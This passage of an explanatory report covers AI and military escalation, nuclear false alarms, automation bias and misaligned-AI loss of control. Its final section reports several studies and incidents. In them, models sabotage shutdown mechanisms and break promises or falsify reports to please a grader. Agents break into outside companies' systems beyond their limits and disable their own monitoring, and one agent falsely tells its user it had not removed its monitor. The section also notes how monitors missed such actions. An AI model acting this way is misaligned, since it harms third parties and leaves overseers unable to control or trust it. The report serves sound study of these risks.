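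The point about holding fire weakens once an exchange has begun. In the essay's cyber war, as in the border battle, the side that switches off retaliation first is exposed to an enemy who may not stop. Sinking a ship also can't be undone, whereas a crashed share price can recover the same afternoon.

### The evidence

No flash war has happened, so the evidence consists of arguments, games and wars that resemble one in some respects.

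The best-known wargame is in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. It was set in a future where China dominated the region, and China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had autonomous systems. RAND reported that the speed of those systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". In an interview for RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said that the machines escalated in ways people had not expected and could not manage.

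A move-by-move account by Junichi Fukuda for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, published the same year, makes the escalation look slower. China's AI chose to blockade Japan by sending one destroyer to one port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew, and China declared victory.

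Human players made choices between these moves, including the choice to sink the submarine. Fukuda blames the escalation on machine decisions that the other side could not interpret and on how psychologically easy it is to shoot at something with nobody in it. His account supports the claim that AI can cause inadvertent escalation, but gives much less support to the idea of an exchange too fast for people to stop. It also describes only one game, and other players might have behaved differently.

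The game does show how competitive pressure might work. RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, which is roughly how the United States and Japan fought. China let machines decide and put crews at risk. The American and Japanese approach was safer, but it left China in control of when to escalate. A defence minister could easily draw the wrong lesson from that result and let machines make more of the decisions.

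Political scientist Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) uses security studies and military history to examine how autonomous weapons might affect arms races, crises and escalation in war. At an event reported in NTI's *Risky Business*, he observed that fighting at machine speed can mean winning faster but also losing faster. A government that fears sudden defeat has a reason to shoot early, even if no machine has fired yet. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) adds that well-used automation could also give leaders more time in a crisis. A computer that sorts warning data in one minute instead of nine leaves them eight more minutes to think. RAND researchers working for the US Air Force were more worried about several forms of automation interacting, which they found carries "very significant risks" for deterrence.

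Benjamin Jensen and two colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, object that nobody had tested such claims. For CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* they ran two games in 2023 with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised a fictional nuclear power in a crisis with another. Only one group knew how far the rival had built AI into its forces. The researchers found no significant difference in the groups' overall strategy or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. They did find a significant difference in the last round, when the group without this information chose more aggressive conventional strikes.

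The CSIS team concluded that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, and thought it unlikely that any senior leader would hand every decision to an algorithm. The second point is plausible, but their games could not test it, because people chose every response and the organisers had scripted the rival's moves. The games were useful for studying how experienced officials react to uncertainty about an enemy's AI, but they left out the interaction of two automated systems. The border battle would also require leaders to hand over only return fire. More rigorous tests are still mostly a proposal. In September 2026, War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* called for a scientific programme, with AI players included, to "move beyond anecdote".

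In the 2026 US-Israeli war on Iran, Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, Newsweek reported in November. Software can thus help find and assign targets at a pace that would once have seemed impossible, but that pace still left time for human review. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, which seven officers working around the clock could complete in a day. This calculation doesn't show whether any reviews were adequate. Press reports citing US officials blamed over-reliance on AI, among other failings, for a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

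It was not a flash war either. Two governments chose to attack, and the reported speed was that of one side's targeting. A flash war needs a second automated system that responds to the first, and the accounts of Maven do not describe one. The war is better evidence of the targeting speed that a commander under competitive pressure would now feel obliged to match.

### Safeguards, and what they would do about a misaligned system

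A military circuit breaker would be a limit written into the response rule. For example, the system might stop firing back after a set number of replies and wait for an officer. In the East–West example, a breaker on one side alone would end the exchange, but that side would have to absorb the last blow without answering it. That blow is 2.25 units if West stops after its first reply and 1,478 if it stops after its ninth. Stopping early therefore does West little harm, provided East's system is only responding. West cannot be sure of that, because East's rules are secret, and East might plan an attack around the breaker if it knew about it.

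Agreements between rivals could reduce that uncertainty. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft operating near each other, such as keeping clear and not simulating attacks. Horowitz and Scharre have proposed something similar for autonomous systems. Altmann and Sauer consider a stronger version, in which the leading powers limit or forbid encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and put nuclear weapons off limits as targets. They doubt that any state able to build such weapons would accept these limits, and they prefer a general ban. They admit that a ban would be hard to verify, because a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may differ only by a checkbox on a screen. They suggest requiring weapons to keep secure records of what the operator and the machine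 each did, which inspectors could examine after a suspicious incident.

Hotline calls take minutes, so they help only if something else has already slowed the fighting. Scharre also doubts that the two sides would believe each other. Soviet officers could have called Washington during the false alarm of 1983, but the Americans would have denied an attack even if they had launched one.

All these measures depend on the machines stopping when the rules require it. The five-second pause in 2010 worked because no program was trying to get round it. A misaligned system that can hide its actions might stay below the breaker's threshold, or wait out the pause and carry on. An incident agreement has a different weakness, because governments can make promises only about forces they control. Such an agreement might still help a little, since a misaligned system would have fewer places to act unnoticed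 in a state that had agreed to keep records and limit its automated systems.

The hotline would probably be the most useful of the three, for a reason its designers never considered. In 2025 Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND ran four exercises for *Infinite Potential*, in which current and former officials and analysts advised the president after a simulated cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players did not know at first who was responsible. If it was China, they wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks before the agent spread. They thought they could not do both.

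Halfway through the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. Many thought it might already be nearly impossible to respond effectively, and they rated the government's ability to shut down the affected machines as poor. A call between Washington and Beijing could at least establish that neither government had ordered the attack, if each was willing to believe the other.

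## Nuclear command, false alarms and excessive trust in machines

Unlike a flash war, a nuclear war could start from an error in a single automated system if the people reading its output believed it. The risk therefore depends heavily on how much people trust the machines in nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack and relay decisions on using nuclear weapons.

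### Which parts machines already run

Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that engineers have automated many parts of nuclear command since the 1960s. Automation can be used for warning, advice, transmitting orders and launch, and an error causes different harm in each.

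Warning of an attack is the part of nuclear command that depends most on machines. Satellites watch for the heat of rocket engines, radars track missiles in flight, and computers compare the signals with the pattern of an attack. The officer on duty therefore starts from a computer's assessment. A machine-learning system might recognise a launch sooner, but its makers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there is no large collection of real ones. An enemy might also try to deceive it.

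Advice is what leaders hear about the alarm and their options. In conventional war, armies already use decision-support systems, software that suggests a conclusion or an action for an officer to accept or reject. Less is public about nuclear forces. According to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, an internal Pentagon memo suggested that the armed forces were using AI from the company Anthropic in areas that included nuclear weapons and missile defence. This could refer to scheduling maintenance or to advising a president.

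In the American system, a person had to activate an Emergency Action Message, and machines then automatically delivered the launch order to commanders in the field.

Governments have been most reluctant to automate launch. The United States chose not to develop its B-21 bomber as an uncrewed nuclear aircraft, and the general in charge of the bomber force in 2016 wanted a crew aboard for nuclear missions. Russia has been less cautious. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear weapon and could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast. Horowitz notes disagreement over how close it is to deployment.

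### Petrov and Perimeter

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged that the system was wrong, and no missiles arrived. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov later explained that he doubted the warning because an American first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and ground radar showed nothing.

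Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. The journalist Joshua Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. Horowitz writes that Petrov reported a malfunction to them. In that version, his superiors knew that something had happened and could have formed their own view.

It is also uncertain what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither superpower would have decided to launch on data from a single source, though a government has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, the ground radars were a second check, and the claim that Petrov alone saved the world assumes that everyone above him would have ignored it.

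Oko's false alarm did no harm because Petrov had other evidence to weigh against it and was willing to disbelieve the screen. Horowitz worries that a future officer with a more impressive machine would find it harder to doubt, and that governments might come to trust the machine so completely that they stopped posting an officer to check it.

The Soviet Union designed another system, Perimeter, for use after a real attack had killed the leadership. Horowitz reports disagreement about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. By most accounts, it would detect a nuclear attack and then contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets carrying the order to strike the United States. A person would still have had to act on the order, which perhaps no living leader had given.

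Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, defended it as a restraint. He argued that leaders who knew retaliation was certain could wait out a doubtful warning. This resembles Schelling's argument about weapons that can survive a surprise attack, but it holds only if the machine can distinguish a nuclear strike from some other disaster and detect whether the General Staff is dead or a cable has broken.

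### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in ten million, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Over ten million days, or about 27,000 years, we should expect one attack and 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 signals a real attack. The exact chance is 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)), or one in 1,011, where *p* is the daily chance of attack and *f* the daily chance of a false alarm. Nearly all the alarms are false, even though the detector is very accurate, because attacks are much rarer than its mistakes.

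| Situation | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| One detector, ordinary day | 0.1% |
| A better detector, with one false alarm in a million days | 9% |
| Two independent detectors of the original kind, both sounding | 91% |
| One original detector, on a day when the chance of attack is one in 1,000 | 91% |

A second detector helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks, or if the same glare affects both, the second may add almost nothing. The last row shows the risk of automatically disbelieving an alarm. An officer who is right to doubt an alarm in a quiet month could be wrong to doubt the same alarm in a severe crisis. September 1983 was tense, as Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on the first of the month.

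Suppose an officer with radar data and experience checks the original detector's warnings before they reach the government. If she rejects 99 out of 100 false alarms, a false report of an attack reaches the government about once in 2,700 years, instead of once in 27. If she comes to accept half the false alarms, it happens about once in 55 years. If she accepts all of them, it happens once in 27 years, the same as with no officer, though the government could still truthfully claim to have a human in the loop.

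A better detector may make the person monitoring it less useful. If it gave one false alarm in a million days, she would almost certainly retire without ever seeing it err, and would have good reason to trust it. Yet about ten out of 11 alarms on ordinary days would still be false.

### Experiments on trust in machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn looked for it among about 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only people in cities.

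Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged whether it belonged to their own country's forces or the enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten real rounds. In most of these, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly described the adviser as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

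People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the higher rate in the middle group as a sign that people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

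Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes correct. The curve therefore shows how much people relied on the machine, and only indirectly how often it misled them. The task was also very different from nuclear warning. No lives depended on it, and participants could usually see enough of the aircraft to judge for themselves, whereas an officer facing a satellite alarm may have little other evidence.

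Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured the error more directly. In 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. They analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as skill in practice.

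The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust by far the more common mistake. That figure is doubtful because the analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, about as many as it would if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and so had no reason to switch. Kahn and her colleagues concede that their measure cannot distinguish distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

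Horowitz and Kahn give a better example of distrust in machines. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. The opposite error, trusting a machine too much, occurred in the 2003 Iraq war. Failures in the Patriot missile system's tracking and identification contributed to two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people, and Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

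The cadet results are encouraging, but the cadets were student volunteers, and the public sample took the test three years earlier. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. Some evidence on newer tools is less encouraging. Researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, according to Defense One (2026).

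Kahn and colleagues add that an officer might follow a machine because of orders rather than bias. The dispute over Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members for the Israeli army in Gaza, illustrates the difference. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system, despite evidence that it erred up to 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. In their view, the system's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Training individuals to be sceptical would do little to change that level.

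### Hype, trust gaps and second-strike forces

In a 2026 article, Horowitz asks when this kind of trust would damage strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first. He admits there is too little evidence to settle the question and sets out the case on both sides.

His pessimistic case goes beyond faulty warnings. Drones, sensors and algorithms might track an enemy's mobile missile launchers and submarines so well that the enemy fears losing its means of retaliation and fires first. This could happen without any malfunction, and it is close to what Posen feared in 1982. Uncrewed bombers or submarines carrying nuclear weapons would have nobody aboard to notice a mistake. And if conventional war became very fast, a government afraid of losing within hours might adopt a policy of launching on warning, or give commanders advance authority to launch.

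Horowitz responds to each of these arguments. An attacker would have to locate all the launchers at once, pass on their positions and hit them before they moved. Tracking submarines would take an enormous number of sensors. Uncrewed craft that could stay out for months might make retaliation more certain for a country with few nuclear weapons. Nuclear war plans often assume that the conventional war is already going badly. On faulty warnings, he argues that armed forces test their equipment strictly, want it to work and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons. He also repeats his 2019 point that quicker detection could give leaders more time.

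He reconciles the two cases by arguing that each may be right at a different time. When a technology is new and hyped, people expect more of it than it can do, and automation bias is most dangerous. Disappointment then produces a trust gap, in which the technology is better than its users believe. He gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better ones that were already available. In a nuclear setting, a trust gap could lead people to ignore a system that had correctly identified a false alarm. With experience, people's trust comes to match the technology's performance.

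The sequence is plausible but hard to use as a forecast, since people in the middle of a hype period rarely know it. Horowitz accepts that some technologies skip the hype, that individuals differ and that accidents can reverse adoption. He also suggests a small trust gap might be a useful hedge in missile warning. The base-rate example supports this suggestion, because there is good reason to doubt even an excellent detector on an ordinary day.

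His main prediction is that governments have less reason to take risks with AI in nuclear command the more confident they are in their second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and allow them to retaliate. He expects the temptation to take these risks to be greater for Russia, which sees itself as weaker in conventional forces, and for North Korea or perhaps Pakistan. Autocrats may also want machines because they distrust their own soldiers. Perimeter fits the prediction well, because a government built it fearing that an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond, but a single case is weak evidence.

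The prediction also implies that one country's AI could make another country more reckless. If American surveillance made Russian leaders doubt that their submarines would survive, they would have more reason to automate, no matter how careful the Americans were with their own warning systems.

Horowitz explicitly leaves AGI aside and discusses algorithms built for particular tasks. His article is about operational loss of control, and his hopeful arguments about testing and military caution are not direct evidence about misaligned systems.

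### Two cases from 2026

During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. American forces had prepared to intercept the ship, but officials called off the operation after finding that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). Two of CNN's sources described plans for an armed boarding, and two others said that military aircraft were already in the air (The Jerusalem Post, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*).

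This account rests on four anonymous sources. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately comment, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Retellings differ on the analyst's role. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, while The Jerusalem Post reports that a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. Keating cautions that outsiders do not know exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error came to light.

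One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement. A boarding might have led to an angry protest or, if the ship had escorts, to shots between them and the boarding party. But if the sources are right, the case shows trust spreading beyond the person who used the machine. Planners and aircrews may never have seen the chatbot's answer. They saw an intelligence report that looked like an analyst's work. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who runs crisis games at Stanford University, told Keating that poor officers always passed on claims without asking where the data came from, and that AI makes it much easier to be confident while knowing less about the source.

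The Minab school strike, on the first day of the war, is better documented but harder to classify. Nobody seriously disputes that an American missile hit the school, and some reports put the deaths above 150. Military Times reported that people briefed on the preliminary findings had told CNN that Central Command drew up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. Investigators also found that someone had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that computer systems had failed to exchange information, according to a Los Angeles Times account summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

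The part AI played remains contested. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that the company has nevertheless changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

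Stale data and over-reliance on AI can both be part of the explanation. A person can enter the wrong information years before a machine turns it into a target, and another person can then approve the target because the machine produced it. Calling Minab a case of automation bias would require knowing whether anybody checked the target and what that person saw. Military Times found that people who had asked about this were still waiting for an official answer, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

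Both cases are evidence about the quality of the information commanders act on during a fast war, and about how many people can handle that information before someone questions it. Neither involved nuclear command or a system with a goal of its own.

### What governments have promised

Four commitments between 2022 and 2024 deal with human control of nuclear weapons.

| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves open |
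|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | How much that person must be able to check |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons | What counts as involvement; how anyone would verify it |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning data, advice and the transmission of orders |
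| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the working of weapons, the validation of orders and human action in carrying out the president's decisions | Warning data and advice that reach the president before a decision |

The Nuclear Posture Review has the widest reach of the four. It includes actions critical to "informing" a decision, so it covers warning and advice as well as launch. But it is one administration's statement of policy, and a later one can replace it. Section 1638 is law, though Congress wrote it as a statement of policy with no penalty attached.

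About 60 countries, but not China or Russia, endorsed the Seoul blueprint, a non-binding document from an international summit on military AI. Press reports at the time listed human involvement in nuclear use among its points. The Biden–Xi statement matters mainly because China joined it. Some security writers maintain that no leader would ever delegate a launch to a machine. If they are right, the two presidents gave up an option that neither wanted.

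None of the four would have prevented anything like the false report about the Chinese ship. People wrote that report, read it and ordered the interception. If a president had received a similar report that missiles were on their way, a person would still have made the decision, which would have fully honoured the Biden–Xi statement. Well before 2026, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, doubted that having a human in the loop gives much reassurance. An article in the November 2026 issue of the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Judging by the base-rate figures, the most valuable safeguards would be warning sources that fail independently and time for an officer to compare them.

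The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a separate agreement that some 60 countries have endorsed, addresses the problem of trust more directly. It covers military AI in general and urges states to train personnel well enough to understand the limits of their systems and reduce the risk of automation bias. The cadet results give some reason to think that training helps.

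All of these commitments limit the authority that governments give to machines, so a system that took access nobody had given it would not breach any of them. It might, for example, alter the data behind a warning while humans still made every decision. Section 1638 comes closest to covering this danger, since the validation of orders is meant to stop a forged launch order. But it is a policy about how the United States uses AI, and such a system would be acting outside any use the government had approved.

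## Losing control to systems that pursue unintended goals

A human in the loop may catch a machine that errs. The argument for misaligned-AI loss of control is about a machine that performs well at something its makers did not want. It has four premises:

1. Training selects behaviour that scores well, but nobody specifies a goal inside the system.
2. A system may therefore acquire a goal its makers did not intend, and may still pass their tests.
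3. Many goals are easier to reach for a system that keeps its resources and avoids correction.
4. A capable enough system could do both, even against people who were trying to stop it.

If all four premises hold, people could lose the ability to direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The argument shows only that this is possible, because two of the premises are about what may or could happen. How likely it is depends on the evidence for each premise.

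None of the premises involves a weapon or a war. The ministry's planner from the first section could have hidden the same kind of transfers while working for a chain of hospitals. The system doesn't need to act quickly either, because if it conceals its actions, it can take weeks over them. A government also doesn't have to delegate any authority, since a system can use a password that someone forgot to cancel.

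### What supports each premise and what people dispute

The first premise, which hardly anyone disputes, describes how engineers build these systems. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader scores only what the model produces, so two models that reach the same answers for different reasons get the same score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Developers also train models on written principles, but through the same kind of adjustment.

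The second premise is more contentious because of the word "goal". Højmark and colleagues also mention a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. The detector learned an unintended shortcut, but it does not pursue a goal. The premise needs a system that still tends towards the unintended outcome when circumstances change, and testing for that requires an experiment.

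A simple example shows why the third premise is plausible. Suppose switching a system off allows one outcome and leaving it on allows nine others. If a goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, it has a one-in-ten chance of favouring shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for idealised agents. In many environments where an agent can be shut down, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

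The weak point is the assumption that goals are spread evenly. Developers do not pick goals at random, and a system that aims to finish the current request and then stop has little to lose from shutdown. Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because it would learn something about their wishes from that decision. This might work, but developers would have to produce the uncertainty by training, so the first two premises would apply again.

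The direct evidence that AI models resist shutdown is modest. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 test runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. They later traced such resistance to unfinished tasks, which suggests that the models were trying to complete their work rather than to survive.

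The fourth premise depends on how a system's abilities compare with those of the people and software guarding it, and both sets of abilities are improving. OpenAI described a case in which it told a model to report its results only in a workplace chat, but the task's instructions asked for public posting. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point, according to thezvi, the newsletter of the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The same conflict of instructions was therefore harmless until a model could act on it. Getting past one barrier is still far easier than resisting a company that has noticed and wants its system back.

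### An experiment on reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI examined pleasing the grader, an unintended goal that training might plausibly produce. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot detect this, because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Stating in the prompt that the grader and the developers want different things does not work well either, since some models recognised this as a test and gave the answer they expected the testers to like.

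The researchers therefore gave two copies of the model different information about the world. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides that described the grader as preferring one style of code and OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never described how any AI model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. If each copy then followed the grader's preference as its own documents described it, the difference between the copies measured the grader's influence.

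The researchers first tested the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this to how they trained that model, which is plausible but also avoids faulting the method.

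They then applied the method to four snapshots from the training run of o3, all without safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of rival authorities and two directions, and ran the copies on 14 coding tests. On average, the grader's influence grew from the early snapshots to the late ones. The balance between the other authorities changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

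In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could finish the task only by using it.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

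The odds in the last column are the chance of breaking the promise divided by the chance of keeping it. For the late snapshot, the odds were 87 to 13 in one condition and 9 to 91 in the other. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model could succeed by falsifying reports.

This is good evidence for the second premise. The late model's honesty depended heavily on whether the grader appeared to reward honesty, even though the documents clearly described what the leadership wanted in both conditions. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained in a way that rewarded cheating on tests. Both were more sensitive to the grader than the originals. On one coding test, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

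The researchers acknowledge most of the limits of this evidence. They studied one training run of one model family on fairly short programming tasks, and the snapshots lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives models before release. The method also cannot distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that does so to avoid being modified, and the third premise is about the second kind.

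### Claude models in real outside systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was told to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was also told there was no internet connection, but a set-up error had left one open. The four incidents covered seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

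In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model then used access gained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Along the way, it looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account. Nobody had asked it to acquire money, so this is a small instance of what the third premise predicts, though the search for money served only the assigned task.

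In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think the real systems they attacked were simulated. In September, it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task that could cause harm.

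Several experiments led to that change. In one, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received from outside systems, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the surroundings were real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before.

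Clear instructions worked better. One line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software by its original route in every replay, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, and 40% of the time when three more turns had passed.

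The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but took the attack to be authorised. It attacked or probed the company in about 69% of replays, but in none after the operator forbade it in a note. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target and tried to abandon the test. A fault in the testing software kept the run going, and the model tried to stop seven more times before it broke into a third party's machine. Its attempts to stop were almost the reverse of resisting shutdown.

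Anthropic found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to evade oversight. It searched about 481 million transcripts for more cases and found no others as severe. Anthropic was assessing its own models, though it has given METR, an outside evaluator, access for an independent investigation.

The researchers also built a simulated version of the test that could be completed only by going outside its limits. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Anthropic thinks broader training on respecting limits explains part of the improvement. It left some of that training out of Mythos 5, partly because employees found the version without it more usable, and now calls the omission a mistake. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem but have commercial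 reasons not to.

An Anthropic test bears on the fourth premise. A monitor that reviewed Mythos 5's written reasoning and actions after the fact flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated and the monitor accepted this. Without the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The model had not tried to deceive the monitor. A newer monitor that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

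### OpenAI's agents and their monitors

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, told Scientific American that the case showed "the problem of misspecified goals". Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that they decided the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen agents going online without permission. Trachtenberg's distinction between losing control and abdicating it, which he drew about the statesmen of 1914, fits this episode quite well, since people may have had control and not used it.

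OpenAI then began publishing reports of misbehaviour under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covered four more in October, including two that OpenAI rated critical but had taken months to discover or disclose. Such delays matter because a company cannot correct a system until it knows that the system has done something wrong.

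On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had disabled their own monitoring. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the workplace chat, and it took that instruction as a reason to silence the alerts. Three days later, OpenAI found that a second agent, while moving a program to a new set-up, had removed the program's monitor to match a model version. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and that the second falsely told its user it had not removed the monitor.

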